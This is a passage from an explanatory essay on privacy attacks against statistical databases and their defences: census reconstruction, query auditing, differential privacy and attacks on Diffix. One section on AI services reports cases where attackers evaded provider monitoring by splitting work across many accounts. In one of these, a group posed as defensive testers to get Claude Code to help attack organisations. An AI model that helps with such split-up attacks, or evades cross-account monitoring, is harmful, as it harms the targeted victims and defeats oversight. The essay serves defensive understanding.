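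This attack is impossible in practice because it asks about every possible group, and 1,000 people form 2^1,000 groups. Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack asks about randomly chosen groups. For n people, it needs on the order of n(log n)² queries, which grows only a little faster than n. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people, the share of secrets the attacker fails to recover shrinks toward zero as n grows.

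Random groups work because a list with many mistakes rarely fits many answers by luck. Suppose the attacker's list of 10,000 people misses 1,000 patients and wrongly marks 1,000 others as patients. In a random half of the population, these mistakes mostly cancel out, but they typically leave a gap of about 22 between the list's count and the true one. If the database's answers are off by at most 5, the list can fit an answer only when this gap is 10 or less, which happens a little over a third of the time. Testing lists against about 7,000 random groups is enough to rule out virtually every list with 2,000 or more mistakes. Checking all the lists would take far too long, so Dinur and Nissim used linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of constraints. This method needs more queries but much less computing.

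Errors large enough to stop this attack don't necessarily ruin the statistics. If the 10,000 people are a random sample from a population in which half have the disease, the count would typically vary by about 50 from one sample to the next anyway. But such errors make it impossible to study a group of 20 people.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an introduction to this work, describes it as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. It adds that reconstruction attacks led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

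A cap on queries is the other defence. One count over 10,000 people carries about 13 bits, so by the calculation in the previous section, recovering 10,000 arbitrary yes-or-no facts takes at least about 750 answers. A cap of 500 would therefore prevent a full reconstruction, but it wouldn't stop someone from using four exact answers to find one salary.

Dinur and Nissim's attacker can pick any set of people, whereas a real interface usually makes users select people by characteristics such as age. Later researchers extended the attack to ordinary tables and regression results, but they assumed that the attacker already knew everything about each person except one sensitive fact. *Anonymization* (2024), a review of data protection methods, describes that assumption as an important limitation in practice. The only documented success it identifies against real statistics that the attacker hadn't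 chosen is the US Census Bureau's attack on its own tables.

### The 2010 US census

The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. The Bureau, rather than the tables' users, chose all the queries in advance. It also swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere before making the tables. It considered the records confidential even after swapping, but it published totals without further protection for individual census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which had only one resident.

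Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether someone could recover the private records from the tables. Most of them were current or former Bureau employees. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to try to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, a resident's full record can be recovered without any computing by combining three tables, none of which contains the whole record. One table shows that the block's only resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he isn't Hispanic.

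For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published count as an equation. If a table lists two women aged 70 to 74 on a block, then exactly two of the reconstructed records must fit that description. Commercial software searched for a set of records that satisfied all the equations. On one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 records fits. It includes a White man aged 67 to 69, so anybody who knows that a man of that age lives there can learn the race recorded for him.

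The researchers also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. With ages sorted into 38 groups, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. An attacker can repeat this calculation from the published tables to learn which records are certain to match the Bureau's swapped file. In an earlier run without two of the table sets, both about race, blocks with only one solution held 83 million people, so adding those sets raised the total by 14 million.

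The researchers then compared the reconstructed records with people's actual responses as they were before any swapping. 46.6% of the records matched on all five characteristics when ages had to match exactly, and 91.9% matched when ages only had to fall in the same age group.

The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers linked them to other files by block, sex and age. They first used commercial databases that the Bureau had bought around 2010. This gave them a race and ethnicity for 166 million named people, which were correct for 68 million, or 41.2%. The commercial data were poor, since only 37% of the entries agreed with the census on where a person lived and their sex and age group. To imitate a well-informed attacker, the researchers then used names, addresses and ages from the census itself, and were right about 209 million of 268 million people, or 77.9%.

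### Would guessing have worked as well?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared an earlier version of these results with guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people, then drew random combinations of age and sex, and found that 52.6% of these matched someone on the block. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block is right for 77.8% of people, so they estimated that 40.9% of random guesses would match on age, sex, race and ethnicity, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau had reported.

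Bureau researchers replied that the simulation let many guesses match the same person. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, point out that someone who guessed "50-year-old woman" every time would score about 57% by this method, even though such women made up less than 1% of the population. The Bureau's own test pairs each reconstructed record with at most one real person.

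That reply is correct, so 52.6% is not a fair measure of what guessing can achieve. But Ruggles and Van Riper were right to ask for a comparison. When Abowd and colleagues made one with proper matching, guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity did about as well for the country as a whole. The table shows how often each method was right when it named a person's race and ethnicity.

| People and outside data | Reconstruction | Guessing the most common answer |
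|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone, accurate data | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Most exposed people, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| Most exposed people, accurate data | 95.2% | 2.5% |

People were most exposed if they differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age group there, and lived on a block where only one set of records fit the published tables. With accurate outside data, about 3.4 million people met all three conditions. The attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million.

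People who differ from all their neighbours are a better test of the attack than the national average. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as White in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and would guess the same if she had never filled in the form. That guess fails for someone who differs from their neighbours, and the attacker can get the right answer only because that person's own response is in the tables.

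Critics also questioned whether an attacker could trust the reconstructed records. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. This is a good reason not to trust the exact ages, but it doesn't apply to the blocks where only one reconstruction fits when ages are grouped. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues that close to 80% of the claimed identifications are unprovable because they involve people who share their sex and age with someone else on the block. That is a fair objection to the national totals, but not to the results for the most exposed people, who are each the only person of their sex and age on their block.

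Nobody outside the Bureau is known to have used census data to reveal an identified person's answers, according to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy. Jarmin and colleagues respond that an attacker exploiting a breach has no reason to report it. Ruggles and Van Riper think that few people would bother, because the work is enormous and voter or property records often contain the same facts. Their point about other records still holds for race and age, but the amount of work matters less now that Abowd and colleagues have published the programs and inputs needed to rebuild all 308.7 million records. Similar methods might also reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage or whether a child is adopted, but the researchers did not try to reconstruct households.

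An attacker also doesn't need to recover the whole database (Keller and Abowd, 2023, *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*). The attack in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real, so an attacker can start with the most likely ones.

The Bureau's large national figures are weak evidence of harm, but its results for unusual people do show a leak. Users could not choose any queries, but the leak still happened because the Bureau had already given exact answers to too many overlapping questions.

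Adding noise worked much better than swapping. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 census's system, which is based on differential privacy, to the 2010 data, the attack was right about the most exposed people only about 22% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guesses made in proportion to each block's mix of races and ethnicities. When half of all households were swapped instead, the attack was still right at least 76% of the time.

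### AI services that answer from private data

A hospital might let researchers ask questions in ordinary English, using a language model to turn each question into a database query that returns a count. Trackers work against this service as they do against the salary table, because the subtraction doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the query. If the model can also read doctors' notes, a researcher could count the patients whose notes mention a divorce, even though the database has no field for it.

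Chat logs have the same problem. Suppose a company shows managers how many current members of each team have asked its AI assistant about depression, but only for teams of at least ten. One person leaves a team of 11, and the count falls from three to two. If nothing else has changed, the manager now knows that the person who left had asked about depression, even though the manager never chose a query. Denning and colleagues assumed that the records stayed the same during an attack, but a service that updates its counts also has to consider what each change reveals.

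The model's mistakes don't offer reliable protection. If it misreads a patient's notes the same way every time, the mistake either affects both totals equally or gives the target a wrong label, and the attacker still learns how the model classified the target. If its mistakes vary between queries, they may make a single subtraction wrong, but the attacker can reword the question, ask it again and average the answers. Dinur and Nissim's result suggests that small errors won't protect the records if a service answers thousands of questions.

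Their mathematics doesn't apply to every AI service. A model trained on health records that answers in prose doesn't add up a fixed set of records, so an attacker has no exact equations to solve, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many questions it would take to recover a record. The model still isn't safe, because it may repeat something from its training data. A service that looks up records and quotes from them can also reveal one in a single answer. The census attack was also easier because nearly everyone is in the census, whereas an outsider may not know whether someone was ever a patient at a particular hospital.

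A hospital can run a version of the census test before it launches a service that returns counts. It can collect the answers to a large set of permitted queries, try to reconstruct the patient records from them, and compare the reconstructed records with the real ones, matching each record to at most one patient. It should also compare the attack with guessing and look separately at patients for whom guessing fails. If 1% of patients have HIV, guessing that nobody has it is right 99% of the time, so the hospital needs to know how often the attack correctly identifies the 1% who do.

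## Auditing a series of queries

A minimum group size fails because the database checks each query separately. Query auditing means checking whether a new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal something protected. At the invented college, an auditor could release the payroll of $194,000 and then refuse the total for everyone except female computer science professors, because subtracting it from the payroll would reveal Dodd's salary. Users would still get exact answers to queries that don't help single anyone out.

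### Before or after the answer

An auditor can work offline, checking a finished log to see whether the answers revealed protected information, or online, checking each new query against the log before answering it. Shmatikov points out in the lecture slides *Query Auditing* that offline auditing detects a breach only after it has happened, while online auditing can prevent one. A hospital that finds a breach in its log can close the user's account and warn the patient, but the user still has the answer.

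Online auditing is harder because the auditor doesn't know what users will ask next. If the auditor first answers a query for the college's total payroll without female computer science professors, it can no longer give anyone the full payroll, which more people would probably want. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security Control Method For Databases*, report that choosing which queries to answer to release as much harmless information as possible is NP-complete, which means that no known method for solving it is always fast.

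A rule that takes less computation limits how many people any two of a user's groups may share. If every group has at least K people and any two share at most r, exposing one person's data takes at least 1 + (K − 1)/r queries. With groups of ten and an overlap of three, that is only four queries. Adam and Wortmann conclude that the minimum is too low to hinder an attacker in practice. The rule also stops a hospital from publishing figures both for all its patients and for those who had a particular treatment, since everyone in the second group is also in the first.

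### Totals as equations

Each total is an equation about the people in the group. The table below is based on an example from Adam and Wortmann, with invented salaries. A 1 means the query includes that person.

| Query | Ali | Bea | Carl | Dina | Eve | Total pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $120,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $180,000 |
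| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $220,000 |

No two of these groups share more than one person, so the overlap rule would allow all four queries. But adding rows 3 and 4 and subtracting rows 1 and 2 cancels out everyone except Eve, who is counted twice, and leaves a total of $180,000. Eve therefore earns $90,000.

Audit Expert, a system that Chin and Özsoyoğlu described in 1982, looks for such combinations automatically. It keeps a table of ones and zeros like this one and simplifies it by adding and subtracting rows, as in solving simultaneous equations by hand. The system refuses any query that would produce a row with a single nonzero entry, because the user could then calculate that person's value. Here it would answer the first three queries and refuse the fourth.

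The system looks only at who is in each group, never at the salaries. The number of steps needed to check a new query grows with the square of the number of records, reaching around 100 million for 10,000 people. That was a serious obstacle in 1989, but a modern computer can do it in about a second. For a database of 1,000 people, any auditor of this kind can allow at most 999 independent queries about totals, because 1,000 would be enough to work out everyone's salary.

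### Why bounded data change the result

Audit Expert only prevents users from calculating exact values, and it assumes that the values could be any numbers. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2002) shows that users can still infer a narrow range when the possible values are limited. For example, a company reports that models A and C together sold 200 units, and that models A and B together sold 4,200. Nobody can calculate any model's exact sales from these totals. But sales can't be negative, so model A sold at most 200 units and model B sold between 4,000 and 4,200, which is probably precise enough for a competitor.

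To prevent this, an auditor can calculate the smallest and largest value each record could have, given all the answers so far, and refuse a query when the gap gets too narrow. For values that can be fractions, linear programming finds these limits reliably but takes much longer than Audit Expert.

Yes-or-no data cause a bigger problem. Shmatikov gives an example with four unknowns, which could record whether each of four patients has an infection (1) or not (0). A user asks for three counts and learns that

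x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, and x + z = 1.

If the values could be any numbers, the user couldn't work out any of them. Whatever z is, setting x and y to 1 − z and w to 2z − 1 satisfies all three equations. But each value must be 0 or 1, because a patient either has the infection or doesn't. If z were 0, x and y would both be 1, and w would have to be −1, which is impossible. So z is 1, x and y are 0, and w is 1. Audit Expert would answer all three queries, and the user would learn all four diagnoses.

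An auditor for such data must check whether anybody's value is the same in every solution made of zeros and ones. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that this problem is coNP-complete (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008, *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*). A method that solved it quickly for every set of counts would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

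Jonsson and Krokhin give a short proof that auditing is hard. A count of one in a group of three means that exactly one of the three people is infected. Deciding whether any set of infections fits a long list of such statements is an NP-complete problem. The proof then adds a person whom no query mentions. If some set of infections fits the list, this person may or may not be infected, so the user has learned nothing about them. If no set fits, every value counts as revealed under the definition. An auditor that could always decide quickly whether this person's value is revealed could therefore solve the NP-complete problem quickly. With a real database, at least one set of infections always fits the answers, because the actual records do, but auditing is still hard with that guarantee.

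These results concern the worst case. Li and colleagues note that auditors can still use standard methods for whole-number problems in practice. They also prove that auditing becomes manageable if users can only select ranges along one scale, such as patients aged 30 to 45. The designer of a fixed form can use this result to leave out ways of selecting people that the auditor couldn't check. The proof does not cover a form that lets users combine age with postcode.

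The auditor could also use a quick test that sometimes refuses safe queries. According to Shmatikov, one such test checks whether each patient has a partner with the opposite diagnosis who appears in exactly the same groups. Swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged, so the user can't tell which of them is infected. But the auditor must look at the real diagnoses to run this test, so its refusals depend on the secrets it is supposed to protect.

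### When a refusal gives the answer away

Shmatikov's slides include Kobbi Nissim's simple example of this danger. A user asks for the sum of three people's values, and the database returns 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three values, and the auditor refuses to answer.

If the largest value were 7, the auditor could safely say so. The user would know that somebody has a 7 and that the other two values add up to 8, but not who has which. The same is true for any maximum above 5. The maximum can't be below 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15. If it is exactly 5, all three values must be 5, and an answer would reveal everything. The auditor refuses only in that case, so the user can infer from a refusal that each value is 5.

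Refusals can also leak information when combined with later answers. In another of Nissim's examples, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor is meant to prevent users from learning any value to within about one unit. It denies a request for the sum of the first two values. The user concludes that both are very close to 0 or both very close to 100, since a sum in between would have been safe to release. The auditor then discloses that the second and third values add up to 50. The second value therefore can't be near 100, so the first two must be near 0, and the third must be near 50.

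In *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi found that earlier researchers had overlooked this problem and that an attacker could use some of their auditors to expose a large share of the people in a database.

One possible remedy is to refuse some safe queries at random, so that users can't be sure what a refusal means. Xiong explains why this isn't enough in a set of lecture slides, *Statistical Databases*. If an auditor refuses every dangerous query and a tenth of the safe ones, a refusal is still ten times as likely when the answer is dangerous. The auditor also has to record its random refusals and recognise the same question in different words, or the user can simply ask again. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) proposes instead that the auditor calculate everything the user would learn from a refusal and account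 for it when judging later queries.

### Simulatable auditors

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, prevented refusals from leaking information by restricting what the auditor may look at. A simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse using only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query, all of which the user already knows. It can't look at the records or the true answer to the new query. The user could run the same procedure and predict each refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

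The auditor can consider every set of records that fits the earlier answers, and refuse a query if its answer would expose somebody in any of those sets. For example, if three values sum to 15, they could all be 5, so the auditor refuses to give the maximum whatever the real values are. The user can then no longer conclude from the refusal that each value is 5.

The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the values are 3, 5 and 7, although the answer would have been safe. Xiong notes that it always refuses to give the maximum after giving the sum. For totals alone, requiring simulatability causes no extra refusals, because Audit Expert checks only who is in each group and is therefore already simulatable.

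A strict simulatable auditor makes a database of yes-or-no data useless, because it must refuse every count that the user can't already work out. For example, the count of infected patients in a group of 20 could turn out to be 20, which would reveal everyone's diagnosis. The auditor must therefore refuse the query, however unlikely that result is.

Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also developed auditors that define a breach probabilistically, as a large change in what the user has reason to believe. If each of the 20 patients independently has an even chance of infection, the chance that all or none are infected is about one in 524,000. An auditor could accept a risk that small and answer. But the auditor then relies on assumptions about how common the infection is and whether cases are independent, and patients on the same ward may well have infected each other. Xiong adds that simulatable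 auditors can take too much computation to be practical.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy avoids most refusals by giving up exact answers. The database adds random noise to each answer, enough to hide any one person's contribution. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

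P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The operator chooses ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more protection. With ε at 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A count changes by at most 1 when one record changes, so the database can meet the definition by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution is symmetrical around zero, and the average size of the noise equals the scale, which is 10 here.

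A user might try to find out whether a patient has HIV by asking a hospital how many patients have it, asking again with that patient left out, and subtracting. If the true counts are 203 and 202, the hospital might add noise and answer 212 and 187. The user learns almost nothing about the patient from the difference of 25.

Users who ask the same question many times can average out the noise, so the operator has to track the total ε across all queries. If a database answers one query with an ε of 0.1 and another with 0.2, the two answers together satisfy differential privacy with an ε of 0.3. The operator can therefore set a maximum total, called a privacy budget, and divide it among the queries. The table shows the effect of dividing a budget of 1 equally among the counts.

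| Number of counts | ε for each | Average error | Error exceeded 5% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

An average error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 patients, but it makes a count of 20 useless. Queries about separate groups add less to the total ε than queries about overlapping groups. If each patient is on only one ward, the hospital can publish a count for every ward with an ε of 0.1, and the total is still only 0.1.

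The budget limits what anyone can learn about one patient, even someone who knows all the other records. With a budget of 1, the answers can multiply a user's estimate of the odds that a patient has HIV by at most e (about 2.72). A user who initially put the probability at 50% could raise that estimate to at most 73%, and one who started at 1% could raise it to at most 2.7%. The protection is weaker for groups. If four members of a family are in the database, the limit on what users can learn about the family as a whole is four times as high.

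When the budget runs out, the hospital must stop answering or accept more risk. But it doesn't have to search for dangerous combinations of queries, as an auditor does. Its refusals also reveal nothing about the data, because they depend only on how much of the budget earlier queries have used.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a relatively mature technology but says a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. In March 2025 it published a guide for judging vendors' claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). A buyer should at least ask what ε is, whether it covers one query or all of them, and whether the budget ever resets. A database that renews a budget of 1 every month allows a total of 12 over a year.

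### What an auditor needs from an AI service

To audit an AI service in this way, a provider needs a closed query language, a precise statement of what it wants to protect, and a way to link queries from the same person or group.

A fixed form can supply the closed query language. If researchers choose patients from menus of age, sex and ward, every query picks out a definite group, which the auditor can add as a row in its table. A free-text slot makes the group harder to identify, but some services can still do it. If a language model turns an English question into a database query, the auditor can check that query and ignore the English. If the model reads doctors' notes to select which patients to count, the service can record whom it counted. Open chat has no step that identifies a group, because the answer may draw on any information available to the model.

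The operator of a query form has to decide what information to protect. In the hospital, this is obviously each patient's diagnosis, but the hospital still has to decide what counts as revealing one. A user who narrows a diagnosis down to two possibilities has learned a lot, and Jonsson and Krokhin extend the auditing problem to cover such cases. Facts also depend on each other. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* studies databases in which users can work out sensitive data from the data they are allowed to see. For instance, if a drug is used to treat only one illness, a patient's prescription for it reveals the diagnosis even when the diagnosis itself is hidden.

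The software triage service is harder to audit. Audit Expert and the privacy budget don't carry over to it, because help for attackers isn't a record in a table and an auditor can't combine "critical" labels like equations. However, researchers have proposed separate limits on how much a series of answers may reveal about harmful knowledge.

Refusals can leak information here too. If the triage company withholds its suggested fix whenever the model finds that a flaw is easy to exploit, an attacker can submit many flaws and concentrate on the ones returned without a fix. The company can avoid this by deciding whether to withhold a fix using only information the user already has, such as the type of flaw or whether the customer maintains the software. As with the maximum of three values, it will then withhold some fixes that would have been harmless. Open chat leaks in the same way if a filter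 reads the model's draft answer and blocks it only when it is dangerous.

A fixed form doesn't link queries to people. If one employee asks for the total payroll and a colleague asks for the total without Dodd, an auditor that keeps a separate log for each user will answer both, and the two can subtract to find Dodd's salary. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing would work in practice, largely because of such collusion. An auditor can treat all users as one, but then a stranger's query can block an honest researcher's. Differential privacy has the same problem. Ten colluding users with a privacy budget of 1 each have a combined budget of 10, but if all users share one budget, the first few can use it up.

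### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

AI providers look for suspicious patterns of use across conversations and accounts, but they can't prove that a series of answers is safe. McLeish suggested similar monitoring for databases in 1983, after working out how many fields a snooper should leave blank in each query for the best chance of exposing a record. Operators would watch for users whose queries came close to that pattern.

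In February 2025 Anthropic described a method called hierarchical summarisation for monitoring models that operate a computer. One model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, and human reviewers look at what it flags. This can reveal harm that no single interaction shows, such as possible fraud when a model clicks on thousands of advertisements.

Attackers try to keep each account's history short. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a Russian-speaking malware developer had signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for only one conversation, about one small improvement to the code. An auditor who examined each account's log separately would have seen only one improvement at a time. OpenAI still connected the accounts and banned them.

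Anthropic reported a larger case in November 2025. A group that it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping with defensive testing. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them. In database terms, this was offline auditing, and it happened too late to protect some of the victims.

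A user can spread a series of queries across a very large number of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic linked the accounts using evidence such as internet addresses and technical details of the requests, in some cases with help from other companies.

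These cases show that providers can sometimes link accounts that their users tried to keep separate. They don't show how often providers fail, because providers can't report the networks they missed. Auditing a series of queries also depends on how long the provider keeps its logs. OpenAI's standard policy for business customers in 2025 was to delete abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days. Under that policy, if someone spread a series of queries over a year, the logs of the early ones would be deleted before the last ones arrived. Keeping everything for longer would help the auditor but create another store of private records to protect.

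A fixed form makes some of this monitoring easier. Software can immediately detect that two accounts have chosen the same menu options, or that 50 accounts have each tried a different part of the same search. In open chat, it has to determine whether differently worded questions mean the same thing. But menu choices contain fewer clues about who made them, because investigators can't compare users' language, spelling and habits as they can when people write freely.

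A hospital is better placed to audit queries than a public chatbot, because it can give each researcher one named account and audit everyone on a project as a single user. Two colleagues then can't get around the audit by each asking for one total and subtracting one from the other. However, one colleague's questions may lead the system to refuse answers that the other needs.

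## Diffix, a query system narrowed after repeated attacks

Auditors and privacy budgets both eventually make a database stop answering. The German company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems designed Diffix to avoid this. It sits between analysts and a database of private records, and lets them ask unlimited questions and get nearly exact answers. Its developers released five versions between 2017 and 2022, named Aspen, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. Birch accepted many more kinds of query than Aspen. After outside researchers broke Birch, the developers removed some of these kinds, and Elm accepts little more than requests for tables of counts.

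### One answer from the first version

In *Diffix*, Francis, Probst Eide and Munz describe the design of Aspen. Analysts write queries in SQL and can ask for a count, sum, average, standard deviation, minimum, maximum or median. They select people with conditions such as "ward = 3", which they can join with "and" but not "or". Ranges must have set widths, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, so that analysts can't widen a range slightly to include one more person.

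Suppose an analyst asks a hospital how many women on ward 3 have diabetes, and the true count is 23. Diffix first checks whether the group is too small to report by drawing a random threshold, which averages 5 and usually falls between 4 and 6. If the threshold is 5.4, the group of 23 passes, but a query about a group of four would get no answer. Diffix varies the threshold because a fixed one could reveal a group's size. If it always required five people, an analyst who knew that a group had either four or five members could tell which by whether Diffix answered.

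Diffix then adds one layer of noise for each condition and one for the set of people selected. A query with three conditions gets four layers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they are −1.2 for "female", +0.7 for "ward 3", +0.4 for "diabetes" and +1.9 for this set of 23 women. Adding these to the true count of 23 gives 24.8, which Diffix rounds to 25. Together the four layers have a standard deviation of 2, so about 95% of answers will be within four or five of the true count.

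The noise looks random, but the software calculates it from the query, the people selected and a secret key. The same question therefore always gets the answer 25, and an analyst can't remove the noise by repeating the question and averaging the answers.

The layers for the conditions stop a different attack. Suppose Diffix used only the layer for the people selected, and an analyst knew that a department employed one woman. The analyst counts everyone in the department who earns $100,000, then counts only the men who do. If the woman earns some other amount, both queries select the same people and return the same number. If the numbers differ, she earns $100,000. With a separate layer for "male", the two answers can differ whether or not she earns that amount.

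In a simulation of this attack, where half of all people had the secret attribute, the analyst's guesses were right 60% to 66% of the time. Francis and his co-authors considered that acceptable. They also said they had no formal proof that Diffix was safe and planned to invite attacks on it, possibly with prizes.

### Birch and the loan records

*Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018) explains that the developers wanted the second version of Diffix to be more useful, so they added arithmetic, text functions, lists of values and queries inside other queries. No published attack prompted the new version. The developers knew that these additions gave attackers more to work with, and they blocked some combinations in advance. For example, an analyst could have used rounding and arithmetic to pick out people aged 30 or 40 without writing a condition that Diffix would recognise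 and add noise for, so Birch limited how many such functions a query could contain.

The developers also considered the Dinur–Nissim reconstruction attack, which combines noisy counts for many overlapping groups. They assumed that an attacker would need a separate condition for each person in a group. Each condition adds noise, and in their own experiments the total noise made the attack fail.

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks on Birch. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) describe how they overcame the noise in Birch's answers. They targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' ID numbers and wanted to learn which loans had the status "C".

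They used the new arithmetic functions to select many people with one condition. Each query multiplied every client's number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and included the client if a certain digit of the result was divisible by the query's divisor, either 2 or 5. A divisor of 2 selected about half of the clients and a divisor of 5 about a fifth, and the selection was close enough to random. Combining 25 primes, five digit positions, 14 powers and two divisors gave 3,500 different queries, and each returned the number of selected clients with status "C".

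The noise in these answers had a standard deviation of 4. Cohen and Nissim used linear programming to find the list of loan statuses that fit all 3,500 answers with the least total error. They ran the attack on four ranges of client numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and recovered every status.

In simulations with 100 people and the same amount of noise, about 1,150 queries were enough for 95% accuracy and 2,050 for 99%. The attacker may not need to know the client numbers. In another simulation, the same method found 11 of the 12 numbers in use in a range of about 100, with no false positives. Aircloak had been advertising that France's data protection authority had evaluated Diffix and found it met the EU's standard for anonymity.

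### Secrets in the noise

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that used the noise as a source of information, whereas Cohen and Nissim had to overcome it. Birch added two layers of noise for each condition in a query. One layer was the same wherever the condition appeared, and the other also depended on exactly which people the query selected.

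Suppose an attacker knows five facts about Bob that together fit nobody else in the database, and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker first counts the people without HIV who match four of the facts, then repeats the query with a condition that excludes anyone who matches the fifth. If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical. Subtracting one answer from the other then cancels most of the noise, and what remains has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If Bob doesn't have HIV, he is in the first group only, so the noise that depends on the group changes and the standard deviation rises to about 3.5. The attacker can therefore learn about Bob's HIV status from the size of the difference, even though the noise is much larger than one person's effect on the count.

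A single subtraction gives only weak evidence, so the attacker repeats it, leaving out a different fact each time. The attack worked about 90% of the time on artificial data designed to suit it, but only 64% to 69% of the time on four datasets that were more realistic.

A second version of the attack did much better. It adds conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age is not 15" when everyone in the group is 37, and each one produces fresh noise. As the attacker changes the added condition, the difference between the two groups' answers varies widely if Bob is in one of the groups and stays nearly the same if he is in neither. On the same four datasets, this attack correctly inferred the secret for 87% to 97% of the people Gadotti and colleagues sampled, using a median of 304 queries per person. A streamlined version needed at most 32 queries and was right 91.7% of the time for the 55.4%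 of people it could target.

These attackers knew a lot about their targets, ten facts per person in one census dataset and 40 in another. In a dataset of credit applications, however, six facts were enough to get 93% of the secrets right. The attack worked equally well after the researchers replaced the secret values in one dataset with random ones, so it didn't depend on inferring people's incomes from their education or jobs.

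Aircloak objected that the first version of the attack relied on assumptions that rarely held in the datasets the company had examined. That objection doesn't apply to the second version, which uses Diffix's answers to check whether someone is a suitable target. To make such attacks harder, Gadotti and colleagues suggested a smaller query language, named accounts, monitoring, and delays or charges for suspicious queries.

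### Cedar and Dogwood

Cedar's new rules closely match these attacks. Aircloak's *Specification for Diffix Cedar* calls a column "isolating" if at least 80% of its values each belong to only one person, as client numbers do. Analysts could no longer use arithmetic in conditions on such a column, exclude one of its values or select a list of them. These restrictions blocked the queries that Cohen and Nissim had used.

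To block conditions that exclude nobody, Cedar kept a list of each column's 200 most common values, leaving out any shared by fewer than ten people. Analysts could exclude a value, or include it in a list, only if it was one of these common values. The rule also blocked harmless research. Someone studying hospital stays, for instance, could no longer leave out patients with a rare diagnosis.

Cedar also hid the database's error messages, such as those for dividing by zero, because attackers could learn from them, much as they can from an auditor's refusals.

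Aircloak ran a second round of its prize programme, and Joseph and colleagues published another reconstruction attack. Dogwood followed in 2021 and kept Cedar's restrictions on isolating columns and uncommon values. When Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye (2024) tested Dogwood in *QueryCheetah*, they knew of no existing attack that worked against it.

### Searching for attacks automatically

Experts can take months to find an attack by hand, and they examine only a small part of a query language. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) presents the first software that searches for such attacks automatically. The software needs a copy of the query system and some data similar to the private records, but it needs no information about how the system's defences work.

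The software creates thousands of practice databases that all include the target person, and gives the target a random yes-or-no secret in each. It puts a separate copy of the query system in front of each database, sends every copy the same set of 100 queries, and trains a simple statistical model to predict the secret from the answers. It keeps the query sets that lead to better predictions, alters them, and tries again. Since the secrets are random, guessing is right half the time, so accuracy reliably above 50% means the system is leaking information about the secret.

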